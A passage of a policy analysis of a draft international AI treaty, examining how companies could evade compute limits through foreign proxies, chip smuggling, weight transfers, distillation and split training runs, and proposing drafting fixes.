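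How far such laws reach depends on their wording. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires each party to extend its criminal law to what its nationals do anywhere in the world, but this covers only "natural persons", not companies. An AI treaty that copied this provision would cover A's engineers in H but not their employer. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that implements the Convention as a precedent for making private industry comply with a treaty. Their own text would need to define "jurisdiction" to include what a party's companies do abroad.

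### A company, an engineer and chips in three countries

The three-country example by Scher and colleagues concerns research, but a company could organise a training run in the same way. Suppose the company is in A, the chips are in H, and the engineer who operates them is in State C, which has also joined the treaty.

B cannot attribute the run to A or C, because neither government ordered it. A duty limited to each party's territory would not cover the run either, because the only run is in H. If the duty covers companies and nationals wherever they act, A must stop the company and C must stop the engineer.

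A and C could still blame each other. Article IV applies to an entity that "conducts" a run. A could say that the engineer conducts it by typing the commands, while C could say that the company does, because it chose the model and pays for the chips. Drafters could prevent this by defining "conduct" to include ordering, directing and operating a run. They should also state that one party's failure does not excuse another's. The International Court of Justice took that view in 2007, when it held that a state cannot excuse itself by proving that its own efforts would not have been enough, because the combined efforts of several states might have succeeded.

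If C had not joined, A's duty would be unchanged. If C had joined but A had not, C would still have to stop the engineer. Losing the engineer could delay a run that depended on a few specialists, but the company could probably hire somebody else.

The company could better avoid the treaty by setting up a subsidiary in H to hire the engineer, because the subsidiary is legally a company of H. In *Barcelona Traction* (1970), the International Court of Justice treated a company incorporated in Canada as Canadian although most of its shareholders were Belgian, but it left room for exceptions where people use a company for fraud or evasion. A treaty that covers A's "companies" may therefore cover only the parent unless it also defines when a foreign firm is a proxy.

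### German submarines from a Dutch office

German shipbuilders used a foreign company in this way after the First World War. Article 191 of the Treaty of Versailles, signed in June 1919, forbade the construction or acquisition of submarines "in Germany", even for commercial purposes. In 1922 German shipyards, including Krupp's yard in Kiel, founded an engineering firm in The Hague called Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw (IvS). The Netherlands had been neutral in the war and was not a party to the treaty. Hans Techel, who had run submarine design at Krupp's yard, led the technical work. The German navy secretly put money into the firm.

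IvS sold designs to other countries, whose shipyards built the boats. A yard in Rotterdam built two submarines for Turkey in the late 1920s. Another in Cádiz launched the *E-1* in 1930, and one in Turku, Finland, launched the *Vesikko* in 1933. German crews tested the *Vesikko*, which became the model for the navy's small Type II submarine. Germany renounced the military limits in the Treaty of Versailles in March 1935, and Britain accepted a German submarine fleet in an agreement on 18 June. The first Type II entered service eleven days later.

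Because the construction took place abroad, Germany could argue that it had not violated Article 191. The Versailles treaty did include a duty to prevent some assistance abroad. Article 179 required Germany to stop its nationals from leaving the country to help train foreign armed forces, but it did not cover designing ships for those forces.

A general clause would have covered IvS if the Allies had proved that its purpose was to evade the treaty, and the navy's secret payments were good evidence of that. An effect test would have covered it only if the drafters had defined the effect broadly, because Germany had no new submarines until 1935 but had kept its designers in practice for thirteen years. For an AI treaty, the equivalent would be a company that develops its training methods through a firm in H and brings home only the experience.

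A list of prohibited acts would have covered the firm's work if it included design work or technical drawings. A ban on transferring finished weapons would not have covered it, since Germany had no submarines to ship. A ban on conflicting obligations would not have applied either, because the sales were contracts between companies and foreign customers, not promises by the German state.

The Allies would also have had trouble with attribution, because the navy hid its role. A Berlin newspaper exposed some of the navy's secret spending in August 1927, but the story was about a film company. Customers did know that the designers came from German yards, because IvS was selling their experience. A duty to stop German companies from designing submarines abroad would have let the Allies complain without proving the navy's involvement.

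### Tests for a proxy developer

Drafters could identify a proxy by who owns it, who makes its decisions, who pays for its work or who receives the results. The tests give different answers for different firms:

| Firm | Does A's side own at least half? | Does A's side decide on training runs? | Does most of the money come from A? | Does A's side have an advance claim on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
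| A subsidiary in H, 49 percent owned by A's company, which appoints most directors | No | Yes | Perhaps | Probably |
| A contract laboratory in H that trains a model to A's company's order | No | Only on the size of the run | Yes | Yes |
| A developer in H, 55 percent owned by unconnected pension funds in A | Yes | No | Perhaps | No |

Ownership is the easiest of these to measure and to manipulate. An owner with 51 percent can give up its majority by selling 2 percent to a friendly buyer. An ownership test can also miss close dependence between two companies. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned only about 27 percent of the company, but it had supplied much of OpenAI's computing power and had rights to use OpenAI's models until 2032.

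Who controls the developer's decisions is closest to what B wants to know, but the evidence is in board minutes and private messages. The source of funds is a useful warning sign but a poor test, as *Nicaragua* suggests, because investors and customers finance many firms they do not run. Checking whether someone has an advance claim on the model identifies the contract laboratory, if drafters count access to the model's answers as well as to its weights.

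### The American 50 percent rule

The affiliates rule of September 2025 restricts firms solely because companies on the American export blacklist own at least half of them. Before the rule, a listed company's subsidiary was generally free of the restrictions unless officials listed it too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) counted both direct and indirect shares, and added together the shares of different listed owners.

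Adding owners' shares together can produce odd results. Three listed companies holding 20, 20 and 10 percent of a firm would bring it under the rule even if they were rivals with no agreement between them. The rule also applies through chains of ownership. If a listed company owns half of firm X, and X owns half of firm Y, both firms are restricted, although the listed company's economic share of Y is only 25 percent. But the ownership test does not cover a firm in which a listed company holds 49 percent, even if that company appoints the directors.

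Exporters also had to know more about their customers. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of New Affiliates Rule*, if listed companies with different restrictions owned a firm, the strictest set applied, which went further than the Treasury's similar rule for financial sanctions. According to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*, exporters needed a licence if they knew that a customer had a listed owner but could not find out how large the owner's share was. That is a sensible precaution against hidden ownership, but hard on honest firms in countries with poor company registers.

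The United States suspended the BIS Affiliates Rule about six weeks after it took effect, under the trade deal with China. Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025) notes, however, that the suspension applied to every country. The suspension has since been extended, and DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to the same truce. The rule will return in January 2027 unless BIS acts again.

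Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule works, and the public evidence from industry is thin. In *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, Skadden lawyers Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) advised companies to use the suspension to fix "ownership visibility gaps", the practical problem of finding out who owns whom. BIS has not yet answered the criticisms. It wrote in its extension notice that it had not considered the public comments on the rule and would do so in later rulemaking. It estimates that submitting a licence application takes about half an hour, but tracing a customer's shareholders through several countries could take far longer.

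The American test for rented computing power is simpler and depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires suppliers to check for direct or indirect ownership or control. The same rule introduces a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in America that meet reporting conditions. However, a company can move its headquarters, as the Chinese-founded AI start-up Manus did in 2025 when it went to Singapore, and a joint venture with three equal owners may have no ultimate parent.

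A 2012 American law on Iran sanctions is a better model for a treaty. It makes an American parent liable for its foreign subsidiary's dealings with Iran if the parent owns at least half of the subsidiary, holds most of the board seats, or otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions. This would cover the 49 percent subsidiary. Because the penalty falls on the parent, A could enforce a similar rule without claiming authority over a company in H.

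B should not rely on A to keep such a rule as national policy. The affiliates rule shows how quickly a government can trade one away, so the treaty itself would have to contain the test.

### An independent firm with an investor from A

A broad test can also make A responsible for a firm that does not act for it. Suppose eleven unconnected pension funds in A each own 5 percent of a developer in H. The founders, who live in H, own the other 45 percent and make all the decisions. They train a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP for their own customers.

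Under a rule that adds owners together, A would be responsible for the run, because investors in A hold 55 percent of the shares. But no fund could stop the run alone, and most would hear about it afterwards. A could order the funds to sell, but the developer would carry on with new shareholders. To protect itself, A might forbid investment in any foreign AI company. H's firms would then lose much of their funding, and H would have another reason to stay out of the treaty.

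But if one fund buys 30 percent and takes a seat on the board, it would see the budget for the run before the board approved it. A could reasonably require the fund to vote against the run and put in no new money. This follows the 2007 genocide judgment, in which the extent of the duty depended on the state's influence. The fund might still lose the vote, but A would have done what it could.

The treaty could presume that a firm was a proxy if one owner from A, or several acting together, held half its shares or most of its board seats. A could rebut the presumption by showing that the owner had no say over training runs and no advance claim on the model. Below that ownership or board threshold, B would need evidence of control, an advance order for the model, or payment for a specified run.

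It is fair to place the burden on A at the higher level, because A can compel its own investors to hand over shareholder agreements and board papers, and B cannot. But A might have to disclose commercial secrets to clear an innocent firm. The parties could instead let a neutral examiner read the documents and report only whether the owner could have stopped the run.

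## Transfers of chips, parts and model weights, and ordinary trade

A developer in H that is nobody's proxy still needs chips, and will probably buy them from A or from a supplier that depends on A. The treaty between A and B does not restrict exports. If its drafters add a ban on harmful transfers, they will have to word it so that hospitals, phone makers and cloud companies can still buy much the same goods.

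### Shipping rules in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues would regulate chips from the factory to the scrapyard. Under Article V(6), a party must give the technical body at least 14 days' notice before it moves AI chips, whether at home or abroad. The body has to approve the transfer first, and inspectors may watch it. Only emergency transfers for safety or security can go ahead without notice. Article VI sets the default answers:

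| Goods | Within or between parties | To a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or a finer one | No restriction | Permission needed; no presumption |

Under a presumption of approval, officials approve a request unless they give a reason to refuse it. The rules are stricter for manufacturing equipment because chips are useful for only a few years, but a factory can keep making new ones for much longer. Without stricter rules, a state could join the agreement, build up a chip industry and then leave.

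Under Article V(7), a broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction. Nobody may salvage or resell its components without permission. Salvaged parts can provide real computing power. In 2023, Chinese workshops were moving processors and memory from Nvidia gaming cards onto new boards for AI servers.

The wording has three weaknesses for ordinary trade. First, it sets no minimum quantity, so "any planned transfer" includes the sale of one graphics card to a student if the card counts as an AI chip. The commentary suggests a lighter system, in which parties make reasonable efforts to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent. Second, the presumption of approval has no deadline, so if the technical body hasn't replied after 14 days, the chips still cannot be shipped. Third, Article VI(4), like the draft's ban on assisting research, binds parties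 but not the companies that sell the chips. Drafters could exempt very small sales, treat silence as approval for deliveries to a declared data centre, and require each party to control its companies' sales.

### The cost of a routine order

Suppose a cloud company in A orders 4,000 H100s for its business customers, at a cost of about $125 million in 2025 prices. The chips might change hands four times on their way from the factory, through a server assembler and a distributor, to the data centre.

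If the sellers give all four notices when the customer places the order, the notice periods run while the factory is still working and cost almost nothing. If each seller waits for the previous delivery before giving notice, the four 14-day periods add up to a 56-day delay. Assuming the chips last four years, they lose about $86,000 of their value a day, so that delay would cost $4.8 million, or nearly 4 percent of the price. A single 14-day delay would cost about 1 percent.

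The technical body's workload depends on the size of orders. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026. If the average order were 4,000 chips and each order were transferred four times, this one supplier would generate about nine notices a day. If the average order were 400 chips, it would generate about 90. Software could check serial numbers and destinations at that rate, but American and Chinese officials could hardly discuss each shipment.

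Repairs could cause operators more trouble than new orders. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips interrupted training 148 times in 54 days. At that rate, a cluster of 4,000 H100s would have a fault about every day and a half, and an operator can't wait 14 days for each replacement. Drafters could let operators keep registered spares on site and swap chips within the same building without notice.

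### Parts with many uses

An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package, and network switches link thousands of these chips. Scientific supercomputers use the same kind of memory, the factories that package AI chips also assemble processors for ordinary servers, and every large data centre needs switches.

The MIRI draft counts networking, power and cooling equipment as "AI hardware", but its transfer rules do not use that term. High-bandwidth memory sold separately would probably fall under the rule for other advanced chips. It could then move freely between parties, but sending it to H would require permission. The technical body would monitor the factories that make it, but would not necessarily know where a buyer in another party sent it next.

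The 28-nanometre line is much too broad for exports to non-parties. Manufacturers reached that level in about 2011, and many phones, cars and televisions contain such chips. The draft does not specify whether selling a phone counts as transferring the chip inside it. Drafters could exempt finished consumer goods and restrict chips sold separately only if they are useful for building AI clusters.

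The definition of manufacturing equipment is also too broad, because it covers machines "used to" make AI chips, which can also make phone processors. If TSMC ordered one of ASML's most advanced machines to make phone processors, either the United States or China could block the sale. The paperwork would be manageable, because ASML sells only a few dozen of these machines a year.

Nuclear exporters faced a similar problem. Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards on exports of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing special fissionable material, such as plutonium or enriched uranium. The phrase covers a centrifuge rotor but not the metal the rotor is made from. In the 1980s, Iraq bought machine tools and materials for a secret enrichment programme, often legally, because these goods also had industrial uses. After inspectors uncovered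 the programme in 1991, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, agreed on a second list for goods with both nuclear and other uses. The list defines many of these goods by numerical specifications.

Numerical limits are easier for customs officers to check, but they don't show what a buyer wants the goods for. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes of a controlled type. American officials said the tubes were for centrifuges, but investigators concluded after the 2003 invasion that they were for artillery rockets.

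Manufacturers can also design products to stay just outside a numerical limit. The American chip controls of October 2022 covered only chips that combined high speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia made a version with slower links, the H800, and sold it in China. DeepSeek used 2,048 of these chips to train the base model for R1. After the United States removed the link-speed condition in 2023, Nvidia designed the slower H20. China imported nearly $18 billion of H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

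The MIRI draft makes such redesigns harder by limiting a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Fourteen H20s are about as fast as two H100s, but they have more combined memory than sixteen H100s, so they would count as a covered chip cluster. For AI chips, numerical limits on both speed and memory are better than a test based on what the chip was designed for, as long as the technical body can revise the limits. For parts, the test "especially designed or prepared" is more suitable because it could cover a circuit board made to link H100s without covering every network switch.

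### What smuggling cases reveal

Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The 90 percent range was 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch combined two methods. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists had reported as diverted or missing, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and allowed for undetected cases, which gave a central estimate of about 530,000. It also estimated how much Chinese grey-market sellers were handling, which gave about 700,000.

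Both methods rely on guesses about how much smuggling stays hidden. Nearly nine-tenths of the documented diversion comes from two sets of allegations, concerning the server maker Super Micro and the cloud company Megaspeed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. That estimate is not fully independent of Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI adapted part of CNAS's method. Trade statistics provide a better cross-check. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

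Even very good enforcement might not be enough to uphold a low training ceiling. If smuggling continued on this scale and officials stopped 99 percent of it, 6,600 H100-equivalents would still get through. That would be enough for eight or nine forbidden runs a month, at about 750 chips each. But these smugglers had to evade only one government, because selling the chips inside China is legal. If China joined the treaty, its police would be looking for smugglers too.

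Prosecutors have proved at least one substantial case of chip smuggling. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China.

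A larger case is still in court. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor linked to Super Micro, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls and to three other charges (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026). Prosecutors accuse Sun and two others of conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of technology (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). One of the two, a Super Micro co-founder, has pleaded not guilty, and the other is at large.

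The alleged methods would be a problem for treaty inspectors. According to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026), Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at a check in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team saw non-working dummies, that the real servers had gone to China, and that Sun and others used a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers just before a government inspection. The MIRI draft requires parties to register serial numbers where available, but inspectors should also switch on a sample of the machines and check the identity built into each chip.

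The treaty also needs to cover sales within A, because if A tracks chips only when they cross its border, a smuggler can buy them from a domestic reseller that has no reason to ask where they are going. A CBS News investigation found that Chinese-owned companies in the United States had sold or leased advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges, still unproven, of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

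### Sending, publishing and selling access to a model

When A ships a chip to H, inspectors can later look for that chip. When A sends H a copy of a model's weights, the original stays where it was, and A can't recall the copy. At 10 gigabits a second, two terabytes of weights take less than half an hour to transfer. A treaty should therefore distinguish four ways in which H can benefit from a model:

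| Route | What H receives | Can A stop it later? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending weights | A complete copy | No |
| Publishing weights | A complete copy, which everyone else can have too | No |
| Selling access | Answers from a model that A's company still controls | Yes, by closing the account |
| Distillation | A new model trained on those answers | Only before H has collected enough of them |

Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the most valuable weights would usually belong to older models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above that level by mid-2025. Developers have published the weights of many, but others remain private. The MIRI draft's transfer rules do not mention weights, so A could give H the unpublished weights of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP without breaking those rules.

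The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 mainly limited chip exports, but it also required licences to export the weights of some advanced models. Published weights were exempt, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The US government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally removed the weights control in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster explains.

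Exempting weights that anyone can already download makes sense, but a general exemption for published weights would encourage companies to publish. If A's company could not send a model to H privately, it could post the weights online for H to download. CSIS expected the American exemption to encourage restricted countries to develop open models. A treaty could instead exempt only weights that were public when the parties signed, or that a developer later published with the technical body's approval.

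Selling access is easier to permit because A can end it. China's October 2026 draft export list of 23 AI technologies covers deploying restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft also exempts technology that is already public and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

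The United States has sometimes gone further and restricted access to models. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Atlantic Council, 2026) recounts that Anthropic briefly suspended access to its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026 to comply with a Commerce Department directive. The government lifted the restriction by 1 July. The two countries that would have to lead a treaty have both treated a copy of the weights as an export, but they differ on whether access is one too. If the treaty did not settle this, A could sell H unlimited access and B could call it an illegal transfer.

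Restrictions by country are also easy to avoid. The Atlantic Council cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which American law allowed. It compares this with spyware companies that set up foreign subsidiaries to escape export controls, as Israel's QuaDream did to reach European customers.

### Distillation

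Many developers lawfully distil their own models, but the dispute between the United States and China is about training on a competitor's model without permission. In June 2026, according to the Atlantic Council, Anthropic told a US Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold nearly 29 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude. OpenAI suspended users linked to Alibaba that month over suspected distillation. In September, The Next Web reported that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

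In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to the November 2026 Reuters report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. It is a standard technique, but that does not answer the allegation about fraudulent accounts. Anthropic, the source of the figures, is a competitor of Alibaba. The benefit of distillation is also hard to measure. People familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several reasons Chinese models had narrowed the gap.

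A FLOP ceiling does little to limit distillation. If each of those 29 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total 58 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so training a model with 30 billion weights on all of them would take about 10^22 FLOP. That is one-hundredth of the ceiling, although training the model that produced the answers might have taken far more than the ceiling allows.

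The MIRI draft would help for monitored runs, because its definition of training methods includes data generation. The technical body could therefore refuse runs that rely on answers from a model above the ceiling, though none of this would apply in H.

For developers in H, the parties would have to rely on the companies that sell access. Scher and colleagues mention the option of banning access from non-parties, but this would cut off ordinary customers, and developers willing to open thousands of false accounts might still get round it. A better rule would require A's companies to identify large customers, look for coordinated accounts and close those used for distillation. A would be in breach if it failed to enforce these checks, but not merely because someone in H deceived a careful company.

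### How countries reacted to the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule offers some evidence of how H might react to restrictions on chips. It gave 18 partner countries of the United States almost unrestricted access to chips. China, Russia and other states under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. According to CSIS, each remaining country could import up to 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027, although approved companies could obtain more.

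The division angered some US allies. Only 10 of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group, which left out Poland and the Baltic states. The European Commission objected on the day Washington announced the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that companies and allied governments were protesting when the Trump administration decided, four months later, not to enforce the rule.

In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) observed that even close allies were calling for computing power from non-American suppliers, and argued that restrictive controls could alienate partners and encourage rival supply chains. CSIS predicted that countries with limited access might jointly develop less advanced AI systems and rely more on open models.

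This evidence is only suggestive. The United States never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, so nobody knows whether countries would have carried out such plans. Allies also had other reasons to want independence, including Washington's growing use of economic pressure. Some countries would have gained from the rule. Buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia who had needed a licence for every chip could have placed small orders without one.

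Under the MIRI draft, H would face a presumption of denial from the first AI chip, which is harsher than the American rule was for most countries. But H could remove the restriction by joining, whereas Poland could not choose to enter the American rule's favoured group. A treaty between the United States and China would also leave H with fewer alternative suppliers, which would make the controls more effective. H would have more reason to resent them, though, if it had no lawful way to buy chips for hospitals or universities.

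### Safe harbours for ordinary orders

A safe harbour would reassure honest traders by declaring certain transfers lawful in advance. The simplest version is an exemption for small orders. The AI Diffusion Rule let most buyers import up to 1,699 H100-equivalents without a licence if they notified the US government. That limit would be far too high for the treaty between A and B, because 1,699 H100s running at half speed could perform 10^24 FLOP in two weeks. A limit of 16 would be safer, but 47 orders of 16 would still provide enough chips to perform 10^24 FLOP in a month. The limit should therefore apply to a buyer's total orders over a year.

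Approving end users in advance is a better solution for large orders. The US government extended such a programme to data centres in 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. Once a data centre meets security requirements, exporters can supply it under a general authorisation without applying for a licence each time. An approved buyer might still resell the chips, and in the cases prosecutors have described, smugglers used companies that looked legitimate. The parties should therefore approve particular buildings that inspectors can visit, and end approval if the operator moves chips without notice.

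A knowledge requirement protects sellers whose customers deceive them. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that advanced chips are going to a company headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's New Enforcement Guidance Clarifies License Requirement*. American law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, and the EU's sanctions test is similar. This is a fair standard for deciding whom to punish, but it does not stop a shipment by a seller who has been fooled. It would work best alongside approved data centres, with sellers protected from punishment if they delivered to one and had received no warning.

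Drafters could also exempt particular uses. The American rule of November 2026 exempts systems that recommend products or posts, because the Bureau of Industry and Security considers them less of a security threat. But the same chips can also train models, so a similar exemption in a treaty would be safe only in a data centre where inspectors could tell which of the two the chips were doing. The rule also gives 30 days' protection to certain shipments already on their way, according to Morrison Foerster. A treaty could copy this more easily, and it would spare traders losses if the technical body suddenly tightened the limits.

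Traders also need presumptions that do not change with national politics. In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of H200s and similar chips to China. According to The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026), the United States tightened other controls that November, after reports that the Commerce Department had ignored smuggling. If each party could change the treaty's presumptions this way, neither its companies nor its treaty partners could rely on them.

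The 2015 Iran nuclear deal provides a model for exports to H. It created a procurement channel through which governments could ask permission to sell Iran goods with both nuclear and non-nuclear uses. A working group of the deal's participants reviewed each request and recommended approval if nobody objected within 20 working days. The United Nations Security Council made the final decision.

Governments submitted only a few dozen requests in the channel's first few years, and the Council approved most of them. Governments used it less after the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, which made many companies afraid to trade with Iran even when the channel would have allowed it. The UN Secretary-General also reported suspected shipments that had bypassed the channel. The channel lost its legal basis when UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025.

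This record shows that rival governments can review sensitive exports together, but not that they could handle the volume of the chip trade. The AI treaty should therefore reserve joint review for exports to non-parties and let most trade between parties go to approved data centres. A hospital group in H could apply for 200 H100s, more than a small-order exemption would allow, if it accepted inspections of them. The parties would have to answer by a fixed date and promise not to sanction companies for approved sales.

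## Training split into pieces below the threshold

The treaty between A and B does not specify whether the company's five parts of 8 × 10^23 FLOP count as one run or five. An aggregation rule would settle this by adding separate pieces together before comparing the total with the ceiling. The drafters have to decide whether the rule should cover successive runs on one model, work at linked sites, or work by different owners.

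The MIRI draft would probably stop the five-part split. Each part exceeds 10^22 FLOP, so the company would need approval for all of them. If the first part is pre-training, the other four are post-training, and each exceeds the separate post-training ceiling of 10^23 FLOP. Dividing the training into smaller parts would avoid both rules.

### 120 runs on one model

Suppose the company trains a model with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, saves the weights, starts a second run from them, and continues this way until it has done 120 runs. Each run is below the 10^22 FLOP reporting threshold, so the company reports nothing. Together the runs use 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP, and the total passes the ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP during the 112th run.

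The draft defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters". B can argue that the 120 runs are one process. The definition supports this reading by including "iterative self-play or curriculum training" as examples, since both proceed in stages. A can reply that a process ends when the computers stop, and that the definition does not mention restarting.

The definition of post-training does not solve the problem in B. It covers a run that follows a model's pre-training, as well as any training of a model that predates the agreement. On that reading, runs 2 to 120 are all post-training, and they total more than ten times the post-training ceiling. But that ceiling applies to "any post-training run", and each of these runs is far below it. The company would be in breach on its thirteenth run if the runs were added together, but no article in the draft requires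 that.

One sentence in Article IV would close the gap: "The FLOP of a training run include all FLOP previously used to train any weights from which the run starts or which it combines, regardless of who did that training, where or when." The company's second run would then count as 1.8 × 10^22 FLOP, so the company would have to report it and wait for approval. The word "combines" covers developers who train several copies of a model separately and then average the weights.

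The sentence needs an exception for models that predate the treaty. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so without an exception a student who fine-tuned it on one chip would break the ban. For these models, the limit should be the post-training ceiling, and only FLOP added after the treaty takes effect should count toward it.

Developers also train many small models to choose the settings for a large one, then discard the small ones. Their weights do not end up in the final model, so the new sentence does not cover them. Under the draft, a large search of this kind already counts as a separate training run, and the drafters could keep that rule.

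### How the cluster limit helps

Outside a monitored facility, the company could use no more than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Their calculation assumes 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as the more usual 16-bit numbers. At the 8-bit rate, the 120 runs would take about 790 days.

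Few developers would wait that long today, because a very long run falls behind one that starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman's MIRI paper *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates the longest worthwhile run by dividing one by the combined yearly growth rates of hardware, software and spending. At recent rates, the limit is about four and a half months. Rahman then assumes that a treaty would slow hardware progress to 6 percent a year, software progress to 50 percent and spending growth to 3 percent, which raises the limit to 740 days. A successful treaty would therefore make slow training more attractive, and a two-year run on 16 H100s would be barely worthwhile.

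The cluster limit does not slow the company down inside a monitored data centre, where 4,000 H100s running at half speed on 16-bit numbers could finish each run in about 75 minutes and all 120 in a little over six days. Inspectors might well notice the series, but Article IV allows runs of this size "without oversight or approval" from the technical body, so they would have no clear grounds for stopping it without the aggregation sentence.

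### Linked sites

The draft deals with training split across sites mainly through its definition of a covered chip cluster. Chips in different buildings form one cluster if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if the chips are "networked to perform workloads together". The second test has no minimum speed and no maximum distance. Two sites in different cities with 12 H100s each would be a cluster of 24 if they trained a model together, and their owners would have to move the chips into a monitored facility.

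Chips in the same place also count as a cluster, even if they aren't linked. Three standard servers with eight H100s each are covered if they are in one building. Two unrelated companies that each keep ten H100s in the same commercial data centre would also be covered, because together they have a cluster of 20. Drafters could exempt unconnected chips with different owners if the operator of the building keeps a register.

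The definition begins with "any set of AI chips or networked cluster", but only "networked cluster" is defined. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes the chips of twenty unrelated laboratories. Scher and colleagues presumably did not mean this, and deleting "any set of AI chips or" would fix the problem.

Article V bans breaking up clusters. Parties may not "disaggregate, conceal, or otherwise reassign chips" to take a cluster outside the definition, and they may not rotate small stockpiles between sites to defeat monitoring. Like the ban on assisting research, this binds parties, not companies. It also starts only when the agreement enters into force, so a company with 64 H100s could divide them into four sets of 16 while legislatures were still ratifying. Article 18 of the Vienna Convention obliges states that have signed a treaty not to defeat its purpose in the meantime, but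 B would struggle to apply such a general duty to one company's chips. A baseline date would be clearer, with any cluster existing on the day of signature staying covered until its chips were in a monitored facility or the technical body had released them. A university that wanted to give half of its 24 H100s to another could then ask for a release.

Clusters that cross borders create another gap, because each party must consolidate the clusters "within their jurisdiction". If 16 H100s in each of A, B and H are linked into one cluster, it has 48 chips, but neither party has more than 16 on its territory, and each could say that the cluster is not within its jurisdiction. The duty should apply to any part of a cluster within a party's jurisdiction.

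Even with these repairs, the cluster definition adds up chips rather than FLOP. This matters less for linked sites than for successive runs, because sites that exchange results during training are easier to describe as a single "computational process".

### Why MIRI added a memory limit

The original definition measured a cluster only by its computing capacity. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains why that changed. The drafters had chosen 25 gigabits a second because almost all internet connections outside data centres are slower, and developers generally thought such connections too slow for training a large model. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges compressed updates with the others.

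The draft already prohibited splitting a training run this way, since the chips would be working together. But as MIRI puts it, "forbidden things aren't necessarily enforceable". If inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger training run.

The drafters therefore added the memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. Under the basic method, each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model. A small model improves less and less with further training. According to Rahman, the limit cuts the largest model that fits on one unregistered site from about 240 billion weights to 91 billion.

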